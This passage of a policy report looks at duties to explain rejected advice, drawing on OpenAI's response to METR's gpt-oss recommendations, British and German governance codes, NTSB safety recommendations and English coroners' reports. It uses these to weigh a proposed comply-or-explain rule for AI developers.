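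OpenAI lists the request as implemented, saying that it clarified the criteria, kept ProtocolQA as a required part of the assessment, and edited the paper accordingly. METR accepts that OpenAI explained what ProtocolQA adds. But for the criteria, Wallace and colleagues describe the decision about risk as "a holistic process" that takes in test results, threat models, available safeguards and more. This description is consistent with the Preparedness Framework, which leaves room for overall judgment, but it does not specify which expert baselines a model would have to exceed.

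METR raised the point again after the paper came out, and OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical capability. METR reports that the company did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them. Fixing a threshold before a test is good practice because it stops a company from changing the threshold after seeing the result. Outsiders can be sure of this only if someone other than the company can confirm what the threshold was. METR suggested that developers could update their thresholds regularly, provided they showed each version to the public or to outside reviewers before any evaluation that used it.

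This was the weakest of OpenAI's answers, and it does not appear in the published list. It became public because METR asked a second time and was able to publish the reply. By then, OpenAI had already released the models. The sample clause would give a developer 30 days after its decision to explain it, which may be soon enough for a model the developer can withdraw. A developer cannot recall open weights if its explanation turns out to be poor, so a rule might have to require publishing the explanation before release.

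METR made one material edit to its account after OpenAI reviewed it, and that edit concerned the same item. METR had compared the published paper with the earlier draft to show how OpenAI had followed up on the request for criteria. OpenAI regards the content of pre-release drafts as confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison. METR complied, disclosed that it had done so, and wrote that its conclusions had not changed. OpenAI was claiming credit for having edited the paper, and the comparison was the most direct evidence of what OpenAI had changed, although companies often have good reasons to keep drafts private.

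### Whether other lists have followed

OpenAI did not change its count after METR objected. In June 2026 the online version of the card still listed the criteria as implemented and gave reasons for the same three refusals. It corrected a misspelt test name in one of those reasons.

OpenAI said in November 2025 that it hoped to use such reviews in other areas where outsiders could not practically run the tests themselves. No later list of adopted and declined recommendations has been found from OpenAI or any other developer, though a long system card could contain one. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that developers publish which of an evaluator's recommendations they will adopt, with a plan for each, and explain why they are declining any important ones. It also calls for periodic progress updates and suggests that evaluators could check afterwards whether the developer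 has addressed their concerns. Such checks would address the gap between OpenAI's count and METR's. The paper's discussion of public disclosure cites evaluators' reports as precedents but no developer's published reply.

OpenAI has since loosened at least one evaluator's terms. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Six people from Apollo will work there for four months. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. An evaluator with that right can tell the public that a question, such as whether to release a model, was outside its remit.

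## Corporate governance codes in Britain and Germany

OpenAI chose to publish its reasons for rejecting advice on gpt-oss, but readers could not make it improve the reasons they found weak. Companies listed in London have had to explain their departures from a governance code since the 1990s, and German law has required a yearly declaration of compliance since 2002. The third premise of the case for an AI rule holds only if a duty to explain produces reasons worth reading and people act on them. Researchers have read well over a thousand of the British and German statements, and their work provides evidence on both points.

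### The British code and the listing rule

By 1991, several large British companies had collapsed soon after publishing healthy accounts. That year, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury, a former chairman of Cadbury Schweppes. Its report of December 1992 contained a code of nineteen recommendations on matters such as independent directors, audit committees and the concentration of power in one person. At the committee's urging, the Exchange added a "comply or explain" rule to its listing rules, which required each listed company to state in its annual report whether it had followed the code and to explain any departures.

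Later committees wanted companies to give more than a bare reason for a departure. According to the governance magazine Board Agenda, Cadbury asked for "reasons", the Greenbury Report of 1995 called on companies to "explain and justify" a departure, and the Hampel Report of 1998 called on them to cite "special circumstances".

The FRC now maintains the code, which has broad principles and 41 more detailed provisions. Companies must apply the principles and describe how they did so. They may depart from the provisions, which include a nine-year limit on a chair's tenure and a requirement that the chair be independent when appointed. Flockhart's *Corporate reporting FRC guidance on comply or explain reporting* notes that the duty to disclose a departure comes from the UK Listing Rules. A company must identify the provision, say how long it departed from it and give its reasons.

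No official approves those reasons. The 1998 version of the code left that judgment to investors: "It must be for shareholders and others to evaluate this part". Unconvinced shareholders can sell their shares, question the board or vote against a director's re-election.

The FRC reads about 100 annual reports a year, publishes its findings and issues guidance. It cannot order a company to rewrite a weak explanation or fine it for one. The Financial Conduct Authority, which enforces the listing rules, can censure or fine a company that omits the required statement or publishes a misleading one, but it doesn't assess the company's reasoning. The FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026) names Rolls-Royce as a good example but quotes several vague explanations without naming the companies that wrote them. Naming those companies would make it easier for investors to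 press them.

The latest version of the code dates from 2024 and applies to financial years beginning in 2025 or later. FM magazine's *UK regulator revises Corporate Governance Code* reported that the FRC made few changes and kept comply or explain. Under a new Principle C, companies should report the outcomes of their boards' decisions and explain departures from the code clearly. The revised Provision 29 is more demanding and took effect a year later than the rest. Under it, a board must declare each year whether the company's most important internal controls worked, and describe any that did not. The first declarations will appear in 2027. A board may still decline to make one if it explains why.

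### The German declaration and the courts

A government-appointed commission writes the German code. Section 161 of Germany's Stock Corporation Act requires the management and supervisory boards of each listed company to declare every year which of the code's recommendations the company has not followed or is not following. Since 2009 the Act has also required them to say why. Before then, a company could lawfully disclose a departure without explaining it, although the code encouraged an explanation.

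The German declaration covers the company's future conduct as well as its past conduct. If the boards say that the company follows a recommendation and later decide to depart from it, they must correct the declaration during the year. Shareholders can take the company to court over a declaration that has become false.

In 2009 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled against Deutsche Bank because the bank had wrongly declared that it followed the German corporate governance code's recommendation on conflicts of interest. The code recommended that the supervisory board tell shareholders about its members' conflicts and how it had dealt with them. Rolf Breuer, the board's chairman and a former chief executive of the bank, had a conflict because the media entrepreneur Leo Kirch was in litigation with both him and the bank. The bank had not reported this conflict. The court annulled the votes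 in which shareholders had formally approved the boards' conduct for the year.

The court then limited the remedy. Later in 2009 it held that an omission must concern something a reasonable shareholder would consider relevant. In 2018 it refused to let shareholders overturn the election of supervisory board members because of an incorrect declaration. The votes that remain open to challenge mainly express confidence in the boards, and approval does not release directors from liability. A company that loses a challenge therefore mainly suffers embarrassment and pays legal fees.

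German courts review whether a company's declaration is true, not whether its reasons are good, so a company that openly departs from a recommendation and gives a weak reason runs little legal risk. But court review does address a weakness of OpenAI's list, on which OpenAI counted METR's request for clear criteria as implemented and METR did not. In Germany, a court rather than the company can settle such a disagreement.

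| | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty | Listing rules | Section 161 of the Stock Corporation Act |
| Who makes the statement | The company, in its annual report | Management board and supervisory board |
| Period covered | The past financial year | The past year and current intentions |
| Reasons compulsory | Since the 1990s | Since 2009 |
| Remedy for a false statement | Censure or fine by the Financial Conduct Authority | Annulment of the vote approving the boards' conduct |
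| Remedy for a poor reason | Shareholder pressure | Shareholder pressure |

### Whether compliance rose

*Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) is the most detailed study of the British regime's early years. It followed 245 non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004 and found that more and more of them complied. An earlier version (Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno, 2005) gives the fullest account of the numbers. Across eight provisions in 1,286 annual reports, companies complied in 8,712 of 10,288 cases, or 84.7%.

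Average compliance with a provision rose from 76.7% at the start of the period to 91.4% at the end. More than 90% of companies departed from at least one provision in 1998, but only 44% did in 2004. The largest gains came on two points where the code had recently become stricter. Compliance with the one-year limit on directors' service contracts rose from 35% to 80%, and the share of companies with a senior independent director rose from 57% to 92%. Compliance on audit committees hardly changed, as the earlier code already had similar provisions.

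This pattern suggests that the code had some effect, because a general trend toward better governance would probably have increased compliance with the older provisions too. The evidence is not conclusive, because associations of insurers and pension funds were issuing their own guidance on directors' contracts in the same years, which gave companies another reason to shorten them.

In 2014, 94% of companies followed all the provisions or all but one or two, the FRC's chairman said in a speech reported in *More scrutiny on the way for 'comply or explain'* (Hinks, 2015). Surveys from 2008 and 2009 found declared compliance above 90% at the largest listed companies in Germany and similar rates in the Netherlands, Belgium, Italy and Spain.

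The recent British trend is less steady. According to the FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025), the number of companies disclosing at least one departure from the code, out of a yearly sample of 100, fell from 73 in the 2022 review to 63 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 25 in 2025. Part of the fall probably reflects a single provision, on aligning executives' pensions with those of the workforce, which used to attract many explanations and by 2025 attracted three. The FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026) reported in November that the number had risen to 39. That was the first review under the 2024 code, and the FRC draws a new random sample each year, so it is too early to say that companies have become more willing to depart from the code.

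These figures rely heavily on companies' own reports. The FRC has found that several companies claiming full compliance had departed from a provision without disclosing it, so actual compliance is somewhat lower than reported.

### Whether the explanations were informative

Faure-Grimaud and colleagues sorted the departures in their sample by whether the company gave no explanation, a general one or a specific one. They counted an explanation as specific if it contained something verifiable about the company's own circumstances. They did not judge whether the explanation made business sense, so they regard their count of good explanations as optimistic.

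Companies gave no explanation for 17% of departures, although the rule required one. Most of the explanations they did give were general. In a typical hundred cases, companies complied in about ninety, departed without explanation in two, gave an unconvincing reason in six and gave a convincing one in two. The worst results were for the number of non-executive directors, their independence and the membership of the committee that sets executives' pay, with more than a quarter of departures unexplained in each area.

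GlaxoSmithKline gave a specific explanation in its report for 2002. It kept longer contracts for its executives to stay internationally competitive in what it offered them and to protect its intellectual property through the contracts' restrictions. An investor could disagree with that reasoning or compare it with what other drug companies did. Reuters had no senior independent director in 1999 because its board considered the appointment "unnecessary at present", an explanation that gave investors nothing to check or dispute.

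The share of specific explanations began to rise after 2001 because companies with poor explanations switched to compliance sooner than others, which removed the worst explanations from the average. Individual companies hardly improved their explanations, even after the collapse of the American companies Enron and WorldCom. Most gave the same explanation year after year and then switched straight to compliance.

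A 2009 study by the consultancy RiskMetrics for the European Commission examined 270 companies in 18 member states. It found that more than 60% of departures from governance codes lacked a sufficient explanation, because companies gave either no reason or one that was too general or too limited. The study also cast doubt on how closely anyone monitored the statements. In response, the FRC informally checked about 60 British annual reports and confirmed that some British explanations had shortcomings too (*What constitutes an explanation under Comply or Explain*, 2012).

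*Applying the 'comply-or-explain' principle* (Seidl, Sanderson and Roberts, 2013) examined 257 listed companies in Britain and Germany and treated their explanations for departing from a code provision as attempts to make the departure seem legitimate. Some companies gave deficient explanations, for example by only describing what they did instead. Some cited their situation, such as their size or a temporary vacancy. Others objected in principle that the provision was ineffective or would cause problems for any company.

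Under the test that Faure-Grimaud and colleagues used, a well-reasoned argument that a provision is bad for all companies could count as a general explanation, because it contains nothing specific to the company making it. This matters for AI because the best reply to a proposed safety test may be that the test does not measure the danger. OpenAI gave this kind of reply when it declined to compare gpt-oss with closed models. Anyone grading developers' explanations would need to check whether they are specific to the recommendation as well as to the company.

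Twenty years later, the quality of British explanations is still uneven. In the 2026 review the FRC found companies that set out why another arrangement suited them, what risks it carried and how long it would last, but it called the overall quality inconsistent and in need of improvement. Its guidance from March of that year asks for five things:

- the background to the departure
- a convincing rationale for the alternative
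- the risks and what the company is doing about them
- whether and when it intends to comply
- language that readers can understand and find persuasive

A company can do well on this list and still put off what the code asks for. The FRC's 2025 review contrasts a weak explanation for skipping an external board review with a more robust one. In the robust one, the company says its external review was due in 2021, but that it considered the matter each year and so many directors had changed that a review would have been of limited benefit. It carried out internal reviews instead and would decide during 2025 what to do next. This explanation is specific enough for a shareholder to assess, but the company had still postponed the external review year after year.

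### How shareholders used the explanations

The regime depends on investors who read explanations and react to them. *Comply or Explain* (MacNeil and Li, 2006) studied companies in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest London-listed companies, that had repeatedly departed from the code. It found a prima facie link between a company's share price performance and its investors' tolerance of departures. Investors appeared to rely on the share price because judging whether an alternative arrangement is as good as the code's is harder. If that is right, investors could accept almost any explanation from a successful company.

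The supermarket chain Morrison, for example, departed from six of the eight provisions that Faure-Grimaud and colleagues examined, and its board had no non-executive directors. It explained that its directors were "mindful" of the code and regularly reviewed the situation. Shareholders apparently accepted this while the company did well. In July 2004, after taking over its rival Safeway, Morrison issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history, and three more soon followed. Over the next year its shares fell nearly 40% behind the FTSE 100. Under pressure from shareholders, Morrison appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005 and four more by September.

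The shareholders disciplined Morrison only after they had lost money, and they demanded compliance rather than a better explanation. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found the same pattern across their sample. Companies that stopped complying fully usually gave no explanation, and in only one case was there a specific reason that was not merely temporary. Managers would presumably have taken more care over their explanations if they had expected critical readers.

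Companies might have given large shareholders better reasons in private meetings than in their annual reports. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues answer that a company with a convincing reason could print it at almost no cost, and that telling only some shareholders carries legal risks. This seems right for most departures from the code, though a company might reasonably keep quiet about a dispute between directors.

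In the 2026 voting season, at least 20% of votes went against the report on executives' pay at ten FTSE 350 companies, down from 20 companies in 2025, according to the *United Kingdom Proxy Season Review 2026* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises institutional investors on how to vote. None of these reports was defeated. Pay votes are only a rough guide to how shareholders treat departures from the code, but pay is among the subjects that anger them most.

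Glass Lewis's voting recommendations suggest that advisers do not always oppose management when a company misses a target. About a third of FTSE 250 companies, or roughly 80, missed a target of 40% women on boards, and Glass Lewis recommended votes against management over it in 18 cases. Some of the others may have given a good explanation, or Glass Lewis may have had unrelated reasons for not opposing them.

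### Whether outcomes improved

A company can comply with the code or explain itself well without being better run. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues tried to test this using share returns. They compared an imaginary portfolio of companies that complied fully or gave specific explanations with one of companies that departed from the code and gave a general explanation or none. The first portfolio returned 5% a year more than the second. After they grouped companies by size and by the ratio of book value to market value, the gap exceeded 12% a year.

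Compliance alone made no significant difference to returns. Companies that departed from the code and gave specific reasons had returns similar to those that complied, so the gap in returns came from companies that explained their departures poorly. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues conclude that a poor explanation can signal poor governance and that investors had not noticed this.

There are reasons to be wary of these very large differences. The researchers did not adjust for momentum, the tendency of shares that have risen to keep rising, and they acknowledge that this could matter. They also chose companies that were in the FTSE 350 at the end of 2003 and then looked back to 1998, which leaves out any that had failed or shrunk in between. Even if the gap is real, it does not show that better explanations improved performance, because well-run companies may simply write better explanations.

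The result also seems to conflict with MacNeil and Li's. If investors tolerated thin explanations mainly from successful companies, we might expect those companies to have good returns, but in the portfolios they did worse. The findings could both be true if investors judge companies by past returns and the ones they tolerate later disappoint them, as Morrison did, but neither study tested this.

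Evidence from German share prices is mixed. Goncharov, Werner and Zimmermann (2006) studied large and medium-sized companies in the code's early years and found that investors valued companies more highly if they followed more of it. Nowak, Rott and Mahr (2005) examined how prices moved around companies' declarations and over longer periods, and found no material effect. If the second study is right, directors would have little reason to fear that departing from the code would lower their company's share price.

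Supporters of an AI rule want to know whether having to explain a refusal leads managers to make a better decision, and none of this research isolates that effect. Annual reports are a poor source of evidence on it. In its 2026 review, the FRC complained that companies too often reported what their boards had reviewed, discussed or decided without saying what changed as a result.

### Box-ticking and flexibility

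Critics of comply or explain say that investors have turned it into a demand to comply. In a 2005 letter to the Financial Times, the chairman of the publisher Informa complained that some shareholder organisations at best ignored explanations and at worst criticised companies for not ticking a box. Board Agenda's *UK watchdog highlights governance code flexibility* (2026) reports that the FRC's chief executive, Richard Moriarty, has similarly warned of "comply or else" pressure that persuades companies to avoid departing from the code at all. He pointed to Marks & Spencer and British American Tobacco, which both kept a chair beyond the recommended nine years, as proof that boards can use their discretion.

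Part of the cause is who owns the shares. The Institute of Directors' *From principles to prosperity* gives the view of a former supporter of comply or explain, who worked at the fund manager Standard Life Investments, that large index funds hold thousands of companies and have few staff to engage with each. Checking a list of provisions takes such a fund less staff time than weighing a company's reasons, so a board that knows this has little to gain from departing from the code, even where it has a better arrangement. The board may then write an empty account of its compliance. The FRC itself blames the pursuit of strict compliance for much of the boilerplate in annual reports.

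The critics disagree about the remedy. The critic writing for the Institute of Directors would drop comply or explain and have companies describe how they apply the code's principles. MacNeil and Li thought the benefits of flexibility were overstated and saw room to move the code into company law. *Thirty Years and Done* (Cheffins and Reddy, 2022) credits the Cadbury code with revolutionising British corporate governance but argues that it is time to abolish its successor.

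Defenders reply that a code can set a higher standard than a law, because a law has to be one that every company can meet, while a code lets companies that cannot sensibly comply explain why instead. Sir Win Bischoff, then the FRC's chairman, made this argument when defending the 2014 figures, and there is some historical evidence for it. In 1992 one person was commonly both chairman and chief executive of a British company, and the code helped to end that. Fully independent audit committees were the norm in Britain well before European law required listed companies to have even one independent member on theirs.

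Flexibility also helps when circumstances change suddenly. In the FRC's 2025 sample, nine companies departed from the provision on audit committee membership, mostly for a short time after board changes. A strict rule would have put them in breach because a director had resigned. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues point out, though, that a law could allow a grace period.

They also propose a way to decide which provisions should stay flexible. For each provision, they compare the number of specific explanations with the number of departures that companies did not explain. If specific explanations are more common, as with the senior independent director, companies are using the flexibility for a purpose. Making a provision compulsory would lose little if unexplained departures are more common, as with the minimum share of non-executive directors. By this measure, the value of comply or explain depends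 on the provision, so regulators could review it one provision at a time.

The evidence supports the defenders' claim that codes can spread a standard through a market. It also supports the critics' view that explanations have been poor for most of the regime's life and that few people have read them closely. Learning has been slow at best, since the FRC was still publishing advice on how to write an explanation 34 years after Cadbury.

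### What carries over to safety recommendations

Under the sample clause, the hypothetical chief executive who released a model against the safety group's advice would have to publish "specific reasons". British experience suggests that this wording is not enough. Under the FRC's criteria, adapted to this case, the company would explain why the existing filters were adequate, what risk remained without the extra month, what it was doing about that risk in the meantime, and whether it would add the stronger filters later. Readers could at least see which of these the company had left out.

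Missing explanations may be a bigger problem than poor ones. Companies left one departure in six unexplained, even though investors could check them against public provisions. Outsiders can't make that check when safety advice is private, so an adviser would need some way to report a missing explanation. The German cases show that false claims of compliance can have legal consequences without judges having to decide whether a company's reasons were wise.

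Slow discipline by shareholders would work badly for AI safety recommendations. A company faces the same governance code every year, so investors can lose patience and directors can improve an arrangement before it does harm. A safety recommendation about a release may matter only once. Morrison's shareholders acted after the profit warnings, and the equivalent for an AI developer would be acting after an accident. Shareholders are also poorly placed to control the leading AI developers, so a comply-or-explain rule would need other readers with enough time and expertise to assess an explanation when it appears.

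Pressure to comply would also be judged differently at AI developers. When investors push a company to follow a provision that does not suit it, the company ends up with a slightly worse board. If public criticism pushed a developer to accept more safety recommendations, many supporters of the rule would count that as success, even if nobody read the explanations closely. But some recommendations are mistaken, and extra tests or delays take up time that staff could spend on more serious risks. A developer that expected criticism for every refusal might accept the easy recommendations to keep its number of refusals low and put its effort into resisting the demanding ones.

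## Accident investigators and coroners: safety recommendations that must be answered

Two public safety regimes require a reply to specific recommendations, which governance codes do not. In the United States, the Secretary of Transportation must reply to every safety recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents. In England and Wales, anyone who receives a coroner's report about a risk of future deaths must reply. Neither the NTSB nor a coroner can force the recipient to act, so these regimes are the closest legal models for the AI rule.

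### The Transportation Secretary's duty to reply

The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It has issued more than 15,800 recommendations since 1967, according to its *Safety Recommendations*.

Section 1135 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation to give a formal written response to each recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) within 90 days. The response must say whether the Secretary will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, with a timetable for any part adopted and detailed reasons for any part refused. This duty dates from a law of January 1975. The NTSB must publish both the recommendation and the response, and since 2024 it has had to do so in a free online database.

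For recommendations about airline operations, the Secretary must also report to Congress every year. The report covers recent refusals and any promised work that the department has not finished, and it explains each missed deadline. The sample clause for AI developers has no equivalent, so a chief executive could release a model, promise to add stronger filters later, and never have to say whether engineers had added them.

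The statute binds only the Secretary, whose department includes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the road and rail safety regulators. Airlines, manufacturers and state governments also receive recommendations, but the NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* only asks them to reply within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent, and to send an update at least once a year. An AI rule would therefore extend to private companies a duty that this law places only on a government department.

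### How the NTSB grades replies

Every recommendation has a public status. NTSB staff evaluate each reply and draft a letter classifying it, and the Board's members approve the classification. The NTSB's *Status Explanation* defines more than a dozen labels, of which these matter most here:

| Status | When the NTSB uses it |
|---|---|
| Open, await response | It has issued the recommendation and received no reply |
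| Open, acceptable response | The recipient plans action that would satisfy the recommendation |
| Open, unacceptable response | The recipient disagrees or is too slow, but the Board wants it to think again |
| Closed, acceptable action | The recipient has done what the NTSB recommended |
| Closed, unacceptable action | The recipient disagrees, and the Board expects nothing from further correspondence |
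| Closed, reconsidered | The recipient has given a reason for refusing that the Board accepts |

The labels distinguish promised actions from completed ones. OpenAI's list for gpt-oss did not need this distinction because the company published the list after finishing the work. The labels also let the NTSB publicly accept a good reason for refusing a recommendation. It can close a recommendation as reconsidered if the recipient shows that the proposed action would not work or would create other problems. Under the British governance code, a company gets no such acknowledgement even if it has an excellent reason for departing from the code, and OpenAI's reviewers had no agreed way to record that one of the company's reasons had persuaded them.

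### Acceptance rates

In 2025 the NTSB closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. That is an acceptance rate of about 90%. The agency's website lists 67 and nine for the same year, which gives a similar rate of about 88%. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) lists rates between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008. These vary so little that they are probably cumulative rates for all recommendations to date.

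The rate for closed recommendations overstates how cooperative recipients are, because the NTSB keeps many refusals open in the hope of changing the recipient's mind. At the end of 2025, 197 recommendations to the Transportation Department and the Coast Guard had the status "open, unacceptable response", including 62 to the road safety regulator, 60 to the FAA and 38 to the rail regulator. The NTSB closed only 43 recommendations to the department and the Coast Guard that year, whether as acceptable or unacceptable.

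Because the database is public, journalists can do their own counts. In *Up in the Air*, Featherston, Sterman and colleagues examined 1,396 recommendations that the NTSB had made to the FAA since 2000. For nearly a quarter of them, the NTSB had either closed the recommendation as unacceptable or replaced it with a new one after another crash. Of the 187 still open, about a third had an unacceptable response. Another group of journalists found that the rail regulator had acted on only five of 81 recommendations, according to *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026).

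### Six years of disagreement about air tours

In 2019 the NTSB recommended that the FAA bring all air tours in powered aircraft under one set of national standards and remove an exception in the existing rules (recommendation A-19-31). It had again found that the FAA's oversight of flights under the general operating rules was too weak to protect paying passengers.

The FAA replied that its interpretation of "aerial work" was best for safety. It added that in April 2024 it had extended its requirement for a safety management system (a formal process for finding and controlling hazards) to air tour operators. It said it was also writing guidance for its inspectors, and it considered the recommendation dealt with. The NTSB answered that a safety management system could not replace common standards and did not remove the exception. In 2025 the Board's members voted to close the recommendation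 and classify the FAA's response as unacceptable, since the FAA planned no further action.

The FAA's replies to this recommendation and to a related one about guidance for inspectors were identical, as the NTSB summarises them. The FAA may have answered both in one letter, but its point about aerial work has little obvious bearing on common standards for air tours. A federal agency can still give a reply that is close to boilerplate, even after fifty years of compulsory replies.

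In 2025, the NTSB closed six recommendations to the FAA after finding the agency's response unacceptable. The FAA maintained that it had addressed five of them. One of those five asked the FAA to alert inspectors to a particular accident and to stress its guidance on the risks when an airline goes through a merger, bankruptcy or other upheaval. The FAA cited a daily broadcast to its staff, but the NTSB noted that the broadcast predated the recommendation and did not mention the guidance.

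METR and OpenAI had the same kind of dispute over the criteria for a High rating, and such disputes seem to be common. The NTSB, rather than the recipient of a recommendation, decides whether the action taken was good enough.

However, an unacceptable grade does not prove the recipient was wrong. Randy Babbitt, a former head of the FAA, told Featherston and colleagues that the FAA must show that a new rule's benefits justify its costs, while the NTSB can recommend whatever it likes. The journalists found cost-benefit analysis mentioned in the correspondence on at least 29 of the recommendations with an unacceptable status. An AI company's safety group would be in a similar position to the NTSB, since it could recommend a month's delay without having to account for the lost revenue.

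### What follows a refusal

The NTSB can repeat a recommendation whenever a new accident makes it relevant. In 2016, after a fatal crash in Akron, Ohio, it asked the FAA to require flight data recorders and a data-monitoring programme for all charter and other on-demand flights. It has since repeated that recommendation five times. Featherston and colleagues counted at least 19 deaths in the accidents that prompted it to do so. These included the 2020 helicopter crash that killed the basketball player Kobe Bryant and eight others. Recorders might not have prevented those crashes, but by repeating the recommendation each time, the NTSB reminded the public that the FAA had not acted.

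Congress can also turn a recommendation into law. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations that March, and the Transportation Secretary acted on them immediately. Its final report in January 2026 contained 50 more (Homendy, July 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*). The Air Current reported in May that the FAA had quietly released its first official positions on them after months of heated debate.

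By July the NTSB was pressing Congress to combine two competing bills, according to AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*. One of its recommendations would require aircraft to carry equipment that receives the positions of nearby aircraft. In simulations, this equipment could have alerted the pilots 59 seconds before the collision. The NTSB also published a line-by-line comparison of legislation with its recommendations, so that legislators could see which ones a bill would only partly carry out. Disclosed refusals by AI developers might likewise matter most as a list that legislators could use later, even if the disclosures did not change the companies' decisions at the time.

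### Coroners' reports to prevent future deaths

Coroners in England and Wales are judges who investigate violent, unnatural or unexplained deaths. Under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, a coroner who finds circumstances that create a risk of further deaths must send a "prevention of future deaths" report to whoever may have the power to act. The recipient has 56 days to reply. Regulations made in 2013 require the reply to describe any action taken or planned, with a timetable, or explain why the recipient proposes none. The coroner can extend the deadline, even after it has passed.

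The duty to reply covers private bodies as well as public ones. The Chief Coroner's list of those who failed to reply, *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026), includes the question-and-answer website Quora, a pharmacy and the Boomtown music festival. In this respect the English regime is a closer precedent for an AI rule than the American one.

Coroners' reports are less specific than the NTSB's recommendations. A coroner sets out the concerns and says that the recipient should act, but does not say how, as the Chief Coroner explained in a summary of reports from 2013. Under the AI rule, such a report would fall somewhere between a finding and a recommendation. The recipient has a lot of freedom in how to respond. For example, a hospital can answer a concern about staff training by describing almost any training.

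### How many recipients reply

Coroners issued 713 reports in 2024, and the Chief Coroner's annual report found only 16 (about 2%) with a reply still outstanding, according to Clyde & Co's *Prevention of Future Death reports* (2026).

Researchers have found much lower response rates. The Preventable Deaths Tracker, founded by the epidemiologist Georgia Richards, found no response to 1,495 reports (28% of the total) and only partial responses to another 741 (14%), according to Patient Safety Learning. *Deaths in the NHS* (Richards, 2024) compared ambulance services and found published replies to 67% of the reports sent to the two best performers but only 35% of those sent to the London Ambulance Service.

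Studies of particular causes of death give similar results. In *Preventable deaths involving opioids in England and Wales, 2013–2022*, which covers 219 deaths, fewer than half of the recipients had a published reply. In *Deaths from cardiovascular disease involving anticoagulants*, National Health Service (NHS) bodies had replied to 60 of 118 reports, and 38% of the 118 had a reply on time. Regulators and professional bodies had replied to only four of 21 reports. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and care homes, had replied to two of six.

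The official and academic figures measure different things. The Chief Coroner's figure covers one recent year and depends on coroners' offices confirming that a reply never came. The Tracker covers a much longer period, and researchers can generally count only published replies, so they would record a reply as missing if it reached the coroner but was never put online. The official list of non-responders also has errors. Clyde & Co's *Coroners seek new approach to encourage compliance* (2025) mentions at least one organisation that appeared on it despite having replied.

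The lower figures matter more for a comply-or-explain rule, because outsiders cannot judge a reply they cannot read. The Chief Coroner normally publishes replies, but under the 2026 policy, summarised in the Chief Coroner's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*, replies that "attempt to challenge coronial decisions" may go unpublished. This exception may be meant only for recipients who want to reargue the inquest. If the Chief Coroner applied it broadly, the public would not see replies arguing that the coroner was wrong, which are the replies an explanation duty is meant to obtain.

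### The content of the replies

*Institutional Abuse, Neglect and Harm in UK Community Mental Health Services* summarises a study by Baker and colleagues (2023) of 210 replies to reports on deaths connected with mental health between 2010 and 2020. Many replies were generic and did not address the coroner's concerns. Others cited an existing policy that would not have prevented the death, or shifted responsibility to another organisation.

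An AI developer could easily write replies like these. It might answer a recommendation for new safeguards by citing its safety framework, or say that the companies building products on its model were responsible for the filters. The FAA's reply about air tours also relied heavily on measures it had adopted for other purposes. The NTSB published a rebuttal to that reply, but a coroner who receives an evasive letter has no power to respond to it.

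### Naming, and the case for penalties

A recipient that ignores a coroner faces no penalty. The Chief Coroner, Alexia Durran, defends this by saying that coroners are "judges, not regulators". Durran's guidance tells coroners that chasing a missing reply would exceed their powers. But they may write to the bereaved family, the other recipients and the organisation that did not reply to note the missing response, and they may forward an inadequate reply to a regulator.

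On 1 January 2025 Durran began publishing the names of those who had not replied, calling the list a "badge of dishonour", as the law firm Ashfords' *Dodging the ‘badge of dishonour’* (2025) reports. Ashfords counted 37 bodies on the first list, 17 of them in healthcare. The Ministry of Justice's *Summary of Rule 43 reports and responses* (2012) had already listed organisations that missed the deadline under an earlier version of the rules.

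Naming recipients who fail to reply may have reduced the number of missing replies. The Chief Coroner's page lists 25 reports without replies for almost the whole of 2024, then 12, nine and three for the next three six-month periods. The Chief Coroner removes a name once a reply arrives, and recipients have had longer to clear the older entries, so the true fall may be steeper. But the page does not give the number of reports due for reply in each period, and coroners' offices may not have confirmed every missing reply. Naming also does not improve the quality of replies, because a recipient can have its name removed by sending a poor one.

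In *Why we need criminal sanctions for organisations ignoring coroner's warnings*, the law firm Bolt Burdon Kemp argues that failing to reply should be a crime. Clyde & Co, another law firm, worries that conscientious organisations will reply while others ignore the duty without consequence. But it thinks a 2% failure rate may not justify major reform, and it considers reform unlikely. Its argument relies on the official figure and would be weaker if the researchers' figures were more accurate. By mid-2026 the Chief Coroner had tightened the procedure for publishing reports and replies, but there was still no penalty for failing to reply.

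### A permanent investigator and scattered coroners

The two regimes place almost the same duty on recipients, who must reply by a deadline and give a timetable for any action and reasons for any inaction. They differ mainly in what happens after the reply. In 2025 the NTSB's recommendations staff analysed 132 replies, held 62 meetings with recipients and others, and made 138 follow-up calls and emails. They can do this because one agency holds the whole file for as long as a recommendation stays open, usually several years. A coroner's role, by contrast, ends with the report. The next coroner to encounter the same danger may be in another part of the country, and no official body monitors whether recipients do what they promised, which is why the Tracker exists.

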